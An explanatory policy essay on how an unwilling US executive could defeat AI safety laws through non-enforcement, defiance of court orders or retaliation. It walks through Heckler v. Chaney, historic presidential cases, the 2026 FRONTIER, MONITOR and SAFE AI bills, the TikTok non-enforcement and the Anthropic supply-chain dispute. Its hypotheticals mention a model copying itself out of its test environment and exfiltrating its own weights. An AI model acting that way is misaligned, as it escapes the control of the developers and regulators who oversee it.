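# Would AI safety law survive an executive that does not obey the courts?

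## How court rulings bind a government, and three ways an AI safety law can fail

AI safety laws are meant to reduce dangers from the most capable AI systems, such as help with weapons or a system escaping its makers' control. Most of the duties in these laws fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. A developer may have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to an agency, or withhold a model that fails a test. Enforcing these duties requires an official to notice a breach and decide to pursue it. If the matter goes to court, the losing side has to do what the judge orders. When the government loses, the people who must carry out the order work for the government.

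This arrangement is old in the United States, and for long stretches few people worry about it, but many have since 2025. In *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, Baude, Bray and Levy see evidence that the executive branch is ignoring and evading judgments, while a Justice Department official said in July 2025 that the administration had always complied with every order. The problem exists whoever is right and whichever party holds the presidency, because any president may one day find an AI statute inconvenient.

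### From lawsuit to action

A federal court can rule on whether conduct is lawful only if someone with standing sues. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could repair. In a challenge to government conduct, the defendant is an agency or an official. A decision against the government is called an adverse ruling, and its force depends a good deal on its form.

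The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) sorts court orders into two groups. Some apply to a policy. A declaratory judgment states that a rule is unlawful, a vacatur cancels it, and a stay of agency action suspends it during the case. An injunction applies to the government itself and orders an agency or official to do something or to stop. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order very quickly to prevent imminent harm, a preliminary injunction to preserve the situation during the case, and a permanent injunction after deciding it. Only disobeying an injunction can lead to contempt, a court's finding that someone disobeyed its order, which may carry fines or imprisonment. A group that persuades a judge to cancel a lax AI rule therefore has a weaker remedy than a group with an injunction, though the judge can add an injunction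 later if the agency keeps applying the rule.

To get a preliminary injunction, challengers must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order serves the public interest (*No One Is Above the Law*, Colorado Lawyer, 2026). For AI, this early stage may matter more than the final judgment, because a developer can release a model long before a court finishes a case.

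The government can appeal, but an appeal does not by itself pause the order. For that the government needs a stay pending appeal (here a pause in the court's order, not in the agency's rule as above). It asks the judge who issued the order, then the appeals court, then the Supreme Court. Until one of them grants the stay, officials, including cabinet secretaries, must obey the order, even if it later turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) to Martin Luther King Jr. and other marchers, who had been sentenced to jail for contempt after ignoring an injunction they thought unconstitutional. It held, five to four, that they should have challenged the injunction in court before disobeying it.

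A dispute over foreign aid in February 2025 illustrates the pace. A district judge ordered the government to pay some funds by 11:59 p.m. the next day. Shortly before the deadline, Chief Justice John Roberts paused the order. A week later the full Supreme Court refused to set it aside, but told the judge to clarify what the government now had to do.

Courts rely on an agency's own employees to carry out a ruling by releasing the payment, handing over the file or withdrawing the rule. Ordinarily the agency's lawyers explain the order to the people in charge, who carry it out. Noncompliance is the failure to do what a binding order requires, whether openly, by delay or by evasion. A judge can respond with a finding of contempt, and the US Marshals Service enforces the sanctions, including by making arrests. The marshals are part of the Justice Department and work under the attorney general.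 But as Just Security stresses, they also have a statutory mission to obey and enforce federal court orders, so an attorney general who told them to stand down would be telling them to break the law. For criminal contempt, the court must also normally ask government lawyers to prosecute, and the president can issue a pardon. Neither obstacle applies to civil contempt, which is meant to force compliance, but judges have seldom taken it as far as fines or jail in cases against the government.

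Baude and colleagues trace the difficulty to an unanswered question about what a court can do if the president doesn't follow a binding judgment, even when everyone agrees that he must.

### Three failures

Even if Congress passes a clear and sensible AI safety statute, an unwilling executive can defeat it in at least three ways that are easy to confuse.

In non-enforcement, the executive declines to apply the statute to a company that breaks it. Suppose the law requires frontier developers to report within three days any test in which a model copies itself out of its test environment. One developer withholds such a result for four months. The agency learns of it from a former employee and agrees that the company broke the law, but closes the case because the White House wants the company to focus on competing with foreign rivals.

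The executive can also disobey a court order addressed to itself. Suppose the same statute requires the agency to publish independent audits of each model, and the agency withholds one. A university laboratory sues and wins an injunction ordering the agency to publish it within fourteen days. On the last day, the agency sends the laboratory forty blacked-out pages and a letter stating that it has complied. So far, real noncompliance has mostly been in other fields. *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (ABC News, September 2026) describes a deportation to El Salvador that violated three court orders.

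The executive can also retaliate, using its other powers against a developer for being careful. For example, a company might find that its new model gives usable help with making nerve agents, block the relevant questions, and refuse when a government department asks for the model without the block. Within a month, customs officers are holding the company's chip shipments for inspection and the department is advising contractors to find another supplier. The Pentagon's treatment of the developer Anthropic is a disputed example of retaliation. A California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company, but *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel measure by two votes to one.

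The three failures differ in who can sue and what a judge could order. Retaliation produces an obvious plaintiff, a company with money, lawyers and a measurable loss. But it may not breach the AI statute, since the government can retaliate through customs or procurement law, and the company may prefer to drop its safety limit quietly rather than fight. In the case of the missing audit, someone has already won in court, and the difficulty is getting an audit that people can read. With non-enforcement, neither the agency nor the company that broke the law has a reason to sue, and the people the law protects may be unable to prove an injury because the risk is spread so thinly among them. A court may therefore never rule on the matter.

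### Why doing nothing can be lawful

Even a plaintiff with standing meets another obstacle, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The plaintiffs were prisoners whom Oklahoma and Texas had sentenced to death by lethal injection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions. The prisoners argued that untrained staff would probably administer them and that death might not be quick or painless. They asked the FDA to require warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from state prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction, and it said it would not act even if it did, because in this area it generally acted only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

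A divided appeals court found that refusal irrational. The Supreme Court reversed, and no justice would have ruled for the prisoners. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging federal agencies, lets people sue over an agency's action or failure to act, except where the law leaves the matter to the agency's discretion. Under Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion, decisions not to enforce are presumed to fall within that exception. He reasoned that an agency is better able than a judge to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has the resources to pursue it. He added that an agency that does nothing coerces nobody, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which belongs to the executive because the Constitution charges the executive with taking care that the laws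 be faithfully executed. The same clause is the usual ground for saying that a president must enforce the law.

Congress can rebut the presumption, largely through how it drafts the statute. The Court contrasted the food and drug statute with a labour statute it had considered in 1975, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. That wording gave judges a standard to apply. The food and drug statute merely authorized investigations. The prisoners relied on its provision that violators "shall" be imprisoned or fined, but the Court treated this as the ordinary language of criminal law, which obliges nobody to prosecute. So an AI statute that reads "a developer who violates this section shall pay a penalty" probably leaves the agency as free as the FDA was. Congress could probably limit that freedom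 by requiring the agency to investigate every report of a certain kind and to sue if it finds certain facts.

Rehnquist's opinion also left undecided, in a footnote, what would happen if an agency "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it amounted to abdicating its duties. Justice William Brennan, who joined the opinion, listed other cases he thought courts could still review, including a pattern of ignoring clear statutory language, refusal to enforce a regulation still in force, and non-enforcement in return for a bribe. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed only with the result. He wanted courts to review refusals to enforce as they review other agency decisions, deferring to an agency when it is choosing how to spend limited resources. He hoped the presumption against review would come to be seen as a relic of an unusual case.

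*Law Enforcement as Political Question (2025)*, in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, describes a Supreme Court that presumes against review and has severely limited standing to challenge government inaction, yet still maintains that agencies may not disregard their statutory responsibilities. According to the article, the Court has never made clear whether the executive's power not to enforce is absolute or whether judges are just badly placed to supervise it. An agency that closes the file on an escaped model has done nothing illegal on the first reading, but on the second it may well have broken the law, even though no court will say so. The result is much the same for the people exposed to the model, but the difference matters to a conscientious official who wants to know what the law requires, and to a Congress considering impeachment.

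This doctrine gives a president a strong reason not to announce that the government will ignore the AI statute altogether, because the announcement would invite the argument about abdication. Closing cases one at a time, and citing limited resources each time, is much less likely to invite it.

### Four presidents

American history has examples of the government both defying and obeying court orders, and lawyers often cite the same few cases. The two about defiance are less clear-cut than their reputation suggests.

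In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled for Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had jailed for living among the Cherokee without swearing to obey the state's laws. The Court held that those laws had no force in Cherokee territory and ordered the Georgia court to reverse the conviction. Georgia refused, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to make it comply. He wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born". He almost certainly never said "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it", a line that seems to have first appeared in an 1864 book, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders*.

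But the federal government was not a party to the case. The order was directed at Georgia, so Vladeck (2025), in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*, rejects it as an example of presidential defiance. That seems right as far as it goes, since Jackson had no order to disobey. His conduct looks more like non-enforcement, and the Federal Judicial Center notes that whether a president must enforce a judgment between other parties remains unsettled. Worcester was freed for political reasons. South Carolina began defying federal tariffs later in 1832, and Jackson's administration, which wanted to isolate it, urged Georgia to settle. Georgia's governor pardoned Worcester in January 1833. The Cherokee gained nothing from the pardon, and their forced removal followed in 1838. In 1957, by contrast, President Dwight Eisenhower sent the 101st Airborne Division to Little Rock, Arkansas, to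 carry out a district court's order when the governor was obstructing school desegregation.

*Ex parte Merryman* (1861) comes closer to open defiance. In the first weeks of the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, along the route between Philadelphia and Washington. Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer suspected of sabotage. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered General George Cadwalader to bring Merryman to court on May 27. Cadwalader instead sent a colonel with a letter that cited the president's authority and asked for time to consult him. Taney began contempt proceedings, and the next day soldiers at Fort McHenry turned away the marshal he had sent.

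Taney then ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, but he never ordered Merryman's release. Tillman (2015), in *Ex Parte Merryman*, shows that the common account of Lincoln ignoring such an order is a myth. Taney wrote that a force too strong for him had resisted his process, and he had the clerk send his opinion to Lincoln, leaving the president to decide what to do. So the army disobeyed an order to produce a prisoner, but what Lincoln ignored was an opinion. The Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Merryman* records that Lincoln kept claiming the power to suspend habeas corpus, that Congress granted it to him in 1863, and that Merryman got bail and never stood trial.

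In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a strike, President Harry Truman had his commerce secretary seize the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he lacked the power. Truman denounced the ruling in private, but he told Congress in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (1952) that he had immediately ordered the mills given back. The strike began the day of the ruling and shut most of the industry. Truman warned that there would not be enough steel for all the essential needs of the defence programme, and asked for a statute that would let him take the mills again. The Senate voted it down, 47 to 32.

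Richard Nixon had more to lose when the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal subpoenaed recordings of his conversations. In July 1974, the Court ruled unanimously in *United States v. Nixon* that he must produce them. In *Statement Announcing Intention To Comply With Supreme Court Decision*, Nixon said he was disappointed but accepted the decision and had told his lawyer to comply "in all respects". He gave the tapes to the trial judge and resigned within weeks because of what was on them.

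We cannot tell from four famous cases how often governments obey. In the Federal Judicial Center's view, officials and the public have respected court decisions in nearly all cases, and *Worcester*, *Merryman* and the resistance to school desegregation are rare exceptions. It may also matter that the orders Truman and Nixon obeyed were clear, and that compliance was easy to check. Every newspaper could see whether the government still held the steel mills, for example. An order to publish an adequate audit of an AI model, or to investigate an incident properly, leaves far more room for token compliance like the forty blacked-out pages.

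The historical record may also overstate presidents' willingness to obey courts, because a court that expects defiance may never issue the order. Baude and colleagues cite scholarship on several rulings in favour of Franklin Roosevelt's administration in which the justices seem to have been influenced by a belief that they could not have enforced the opposite result.

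## How the federal AI bills of 2026 would be enforced

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that imposes safety duties on frontier developers, but its members have put forward three serious proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan announced a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses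 and must be reintroduced.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes enforcement in enough detail to trace a breach from the first report to the fine.

### Reporting and checking

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. Suppose a developer in the top size class (more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) discovers that a model has copied its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to a server outside the company. The developer is three weeks from a launch and tells nobody. Under the bill, the theft or escape of weights is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint.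 If someone might imminently die or suffer serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The report has to go through a confidential channel that the Under Secretary must set up within 180 days of enactment. If Commerce never sets it up, the company can argue that it had nowhere to report.

If the channel does exist, it is open to the public, so an engineer who objects to a company's failure to report can use it too. But under the bill, the Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from anyone else. The Under Secretary can therefore lawfully ignore a tip about a company that has not reported itself. After *Heckler v. Chaney*, a court would probably give weight to that difference in wording.

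Outside auditors might also find the incident. Starting one year after enactment, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit on its website. This duty requires nothing from Commerce, so it is probably the part of the bill most likely to keep working if the executive is unwilling to enforce the law. But the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its own published safety framework.

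The largest developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that sees unredacted records, judges whether the plan is good enough, and reports at least every six months. That duty begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first such organisation with room for clients, so it never begins if Commerce licenses none.

If Commerce missed the bill's 180-day deadline for writing the licensing rules, a firm hoping to sell verification could probably sue because, unlike an ordinary citizen, it could show that the delay had lost it business. If the firm won, the court would order Commerce to write the rules, but the order would work only if Commerce obeyed it. Congress would at least know about the problem, because the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would have to report every year on how many verifiers hold a licence.

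### Suspending a model

Suppose a licensed verifier is in place and learns of the escape. If it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident), it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the model, including its use inside the company, but doesn't have to respond to the referral at all. Congress must receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, but the bill requires no notice of a referral that doesn't lead to an order.

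An executive can also act once and then let the order lapse. The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. But the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. The schedule is tight even for a Secretary who wants to act. The developer can wait ten days before asking for a hearing, and the Secretary then has thirty days to hold it and decide, which can leave only five days to issue the final order. A new Secretary who disliked a predecessor's final order could let it expire within 90 days.

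The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The developer can then appeal. Until there is a final order, no court can review the provisional one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The bill gives nobody a way to challenge the Secretary's failure to issue an order, and under *Heckler* a court is unlikely to allow such a challenge based on other law. The Secretary also never has to impose an order, but must lift one once the risk has passed.

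One clause makes this procedure the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the White House tried to block its model on that ground by some other route. This protects against one form of retaliation, though it wouldn't help a company whose chips were held in customs for some other stated reason. But the clause also prevents other departments from stepping in on that ground if the Commerce Secretary is unwilling to act.

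### Penalties

Missing the reporting deadline can cost the company up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, so a four-month delay could cost about $120 million. The bill says the attorney general "may" sue for the penalty and for an injunction that makes the company comply. It does not give private people the right to sue a developer for breaking it.

State attorneys general can bring the same suit, which is the bill's main safeguard against a Justice Department that does nothing. But a state must first opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write but is not required to. Without those regulations, a state would have to persuade a judge that it could opt in anyway. The Justice Department can also pause a state's case by suing over the same violations, for as long as the federal case lasts. The state can resume if the federal case ends without a binding decision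 on the merits, so the department could not block the state by filing a suit and then dropping it. It could still prolong its suit for years, or settle for little money on terms that a court treats as final.

A developer that ignores an emergency order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison, but only the federal Justice Department can bring either case.

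### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three proposals have a similar structure. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. But they differ a good deal in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

Under the MONITOR Act, private verifiers assess models and a developer needs federal approval before releasing one. If Commerce does nothing, the model stays unreleased, unless the law treats silence as approval, as some licensing laws do. A developer kept waiting has a clear injury and a strong reason to sue. An executive that wanted to make the law ineffective would have to do something more visible, such as approving every model without reviewing it or declining to pursue a company that released one without approval. However,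 a hostile administration could punish a company just by not acting on its application.

The SAFE AI draft depends more on government staff. It would place federal evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use, and models would have to meet government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as sufficient to ban fully automated AI research. The testing would not happen if Commerce never hired the evaluators or later withdrew them.

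Two features of the draft would still work if the Commerce Department did nothing. The draft makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a person with such a claim would need a court but not a regulator. Liability helps only after the harm, and only if someone can show who suffered it. The draft would also leave states free to pass stronger rules, as Jacobs stresses in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

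Timing is a further weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would start only after 18 months. If a president signed it in April 2027, those measures would start in October 2028, three months before the next inauguration. The next administration, which might be very different from the one that wrote the rules, would then decide whether to apply them.

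The table sets out the steps, with the July text standing for the FRONTIER Act.

| Step | Proposal and mechanism | Office it depends on | If that office does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | FRONTIER: developer reports within 72 hours | Under Secretary, Commerce | No channel for reports, or tips that nobody reads |
| Check the company | FRONTIER: yearly private audit | None | The audit still happens |
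| | FRONTIER: licensed private verifier for the largest developers | Under Secretary, Commerce | The duty never begins |
| | SAFE AI: government evaluators inside companies | Commerce regulator | No tests |
| Stop a model | FRONTIER: emergency order | Commerce Secretary, then attorney general | The model stays in use, and any existing order lapses |
| | MONITOR: approval before release | Commerce regulator | The model waits, unless silence counts as approval |
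| | SAFE AI: blocked release or halting order | Commerce Secretary | The model probably goes ahead |
| Review an order | FRONTIER: hearing, then federal court in Washington | Commerce Secretary, then the courts | Without a timely hearing decision, the provisional order lapses |
| Make the developer pay | FRONTIER: up to $1 million a day | Attorney general, or state attorneys general who have opted in | States can sue if Commerce has let them opt in |
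| | SAFE AI: liability to third parties | Courts | Lawsuits go ahead |

### Money and staff

Most of the Commerce Department's steps need technically skilled staff, and the July text does little to provide them. It creates the post of Under Secretary in a line of its definitions, but it has no section setting up an office, authorises no appropriations and contains no special hiring powers. The Under Secretary can charge fees, but only to cover the cost of the register of developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes even the rulemaking power as narrow. An administration that disliked the law could appoint an Under Secretary with a staff of four and leave the reports unreviewed.

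The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft from June. That draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill does not mention CAISI.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues, about a different blueprint also from June, that a requirement to review models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. The centre would therefore need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The paper adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act disagree. In statements collected by Capitol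 Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers can keep pace.

The institute may be right about speed and independence, but private verifiers have an advantage if the executive is unwilling to enforce the law. Developers hire them, so a budget freeze in Washington would not stop their work. The July text loses much of this advantage by making everything wait for the first federal licence. Congress could keep more of it by letting a verifier start work provisionally if Commerce misses its deadline.

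Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would not override stronger state laws, which fixes one problem with the July text. That text barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. They also report that the revision still sets no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison mentions a new regulator in the Commerce Department but no budget or staff for it, so the criticism about capacity is still unanswered. Even if the bill authorised money, Congress would have to appropriate it each year and the executive would have to spend it, which was the issue in the foreign aid dispute of 2025.

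### Testing without a statute

Until Congress passes one of these bills, federal testing of frontier models depends on agreements with developers and on presidential decisions. CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*), tests models that developers agree to share. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

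The government now asks for more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has not passed a law requiring either the approval or the audits.

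In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders that the labs' transparency commitments go only as far as the companies allow. Those commitments also depend on a president who wants them. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, and can tell CAISI to stop testing. Anyone who sued over the tests would have a weak case, because no statute requires them.

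A president has already revoked one federal requirement to report AI safety tests. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Policy later shifted the other way almost as suddenly. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. He traces its change of tone to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking ability.

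## TikTok and Anthropic: two disputes over technology law and presidential power

A president can legally revoke an executive order with one signature. On the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he also took the more unusual step of telling the Justice Department not to enforce a statute on the video app TikTok, which Congress had passed by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld three days earlier. The TikTok statute is probably the closest recent precedent for an AI safety law that a president would rather not apply.

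### TikTok: a law with one enforcer

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. Its supporters feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to collect data on the app's 170 million American users or to influence what they watched. ByteDance had until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok. If it did not, American companies could no longer lawfully offer the app in an app store or host it on their servers. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

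An app store or hosting company could owe penalties of up to $5,000 for every user who reached TikTok because of its violation, or $850 billion for 170 million users. But only the attorney general could sue to collect them.

Under the TikTok law, the attorney general "shall" investigate potential violations and, on finding one, "shall" pursue enforcement. That wording is close to the labour statute that the Supreme Court contrasted with the food and drug law in *Heckler v. Chaney*, so on paper the TikTok law left the attorney general much less discretion than most statutes do.

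TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, the justices unanimously rejected the challenge, mainly because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. TikTok shut down in the United States the following night. Trump, who was about to take office, promised an order protecting the companies that served it, and the app came back within a day.

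On January 20, Trump ordered the attorney general to take no enforcement action for 75 days. He did not use the extension in the statute, and he could hardly have met its conditions, since there was no binding agreement to sell TikTok. He renewed the order in April, June and twice in September.

The order also told the attorney general to write to the companies. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, and restored it only after Attorney General Pam Bondi had sent them written assurances. The letters became public in July 2025, after a software engineer, Tony Tan, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. They told Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law and incurred no liability by serving TikTok, and that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims it might have had.

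That last step went well beyond declining to sue. The government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that breaks a law under a friendly administration can still be sued by the next one. The letters were meant to remove that risk. Bondi based them on the attorney general's control over the government's lawsuits, including the power to settle them, and on the president's responsibility for national security. A later court would probably not accept this. A settlement usually ends a dispute in return for something, whereas these letters gave up penalties for nothing and covered conduct that was still going on. They look more like the power to dispense with statutes, which the English Bill of Rights denied to the crown in 1689. Even so, the letters were evidently enough for companies deciding whether to host the app.

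Almost nobody could challenge any of this in court. People who wanted to keep using TikTok had no reason to sue, and those worried about their data could delete the app. Members of Congress generally cannot sue because the executive has ignored their votes, under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). States had little chance after *United States v. Texas* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests. The majority suggested that the answer might differ if the executive wholly abandoned its duty to enforce a law, but a plaintiff would still have to show a concrete injury. The best candidates were rival platforms such as Meta and Snap, which could have argued that TikTok was taking advertising revenue it had no legal right to earn. Neither sued. Large technology companies also deal with the same administration on mergers, tariffs and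 contracts, which may have discouraged them from suing. Google, whose YouTube competes with TikTok, held one of the letters itself.

*Heckler* left open whether courts can review a non-enforcement policy so extreme that it amounts to abdication of a legal duty, which ought to make presidents wary of announcing one. Trump announced his policy of not enforcing the TikTok law in five signed orders, and no court had ruled on whether it was lawful by the time the dispute ended. A president may therefore risk less by openly refusing to enforce a law than the doctrine implies, at least where the law's benefits are spread across the whole public.

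The dispute ended in a sale on January 22, 2026, a year after the law's deadline, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the statute's 20 percent limit. The act also forbids a continuing operational relationship with the old owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, and the venture uses an algorithm licensed from ByteDance. The act leaves it to the president to decide whether such a sale qualifies, and the president, who had suspended the law, certified that this one met its terms.

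Trump's defenders can fairly reply that Congress wanted a sale rather than a ban and got one, and that few members of either party objected strongly to the delay. But the sale depended on Trump wanting a deal. If he had preferred to leave ByteDance in charge, he could have used the same orders and letters to do so.

The government did not defy a court when it declined to enforce the TikTok statute. The Supreme Court had rejected TikTok's challenge to the law, but its judgment did not order the government to do anything. The dispute is therefore good evidence about non-enforcement but very little evidence about whether an administration would obey an injunction.

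The TikTok law says the attorney general "shall" enforce it, while the July text of the FRONTIER Act says only that the attorney general "may" sue. Stronger wording would help only if someone had standing to hold the attorney general to it. Congress could do more by giving a second enforcer power to act without federal permission. It could also bar the attorney general from waiving penalties for future conduct, and lengthen the time limit for suing. With a five-year limit, a two-term president could let every violation from the first three years expire before a successor took office.

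### Anthropic: a demand for "all lawful uses"

In the TikTok case the executive protected companies from a law, but in the Anthropic dispute it used the government's purchasing powers against a company that would not give up two safety limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the events, mostly from undisputed facts.

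American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

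On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree or be labeled a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

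Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label and that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3 under two statutes.

The statutes, sections 3252 and 4713, are similar, but their differences shaped much of what followed. Section 3252 covers national security systems and defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Section 4713 refers to "any person" and covers manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. It also reaches further into ordinary purchasing, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide for contractors by the law firm A&O Shearman. Only the D.C.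 Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review actions taken under section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| First ruling | March 26: Judge Rita Lin blocks the label | April 8: the court declines to pause the label |
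| Main ruling | August 27: Lin rules the label unlawful | September 25: the court upholds the label, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | The government can appeal | October 13: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin's injunction of March 26 also suspended Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but it let the Pentagon use ordinary means to stop buying Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed that against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

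### Why Judge Lin ruled for the company

Lin's main finding on August 27 was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. The two restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern before the argument became public. After it did, a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's only analysis of the danger, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government answered that it would have reached the same conclusion if the company had refused without public criticism. Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

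She also found that the government's technical case had failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that if they wanted to.

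The procedure was also faulty. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusation before the government acted. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters to the committees discussed none. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

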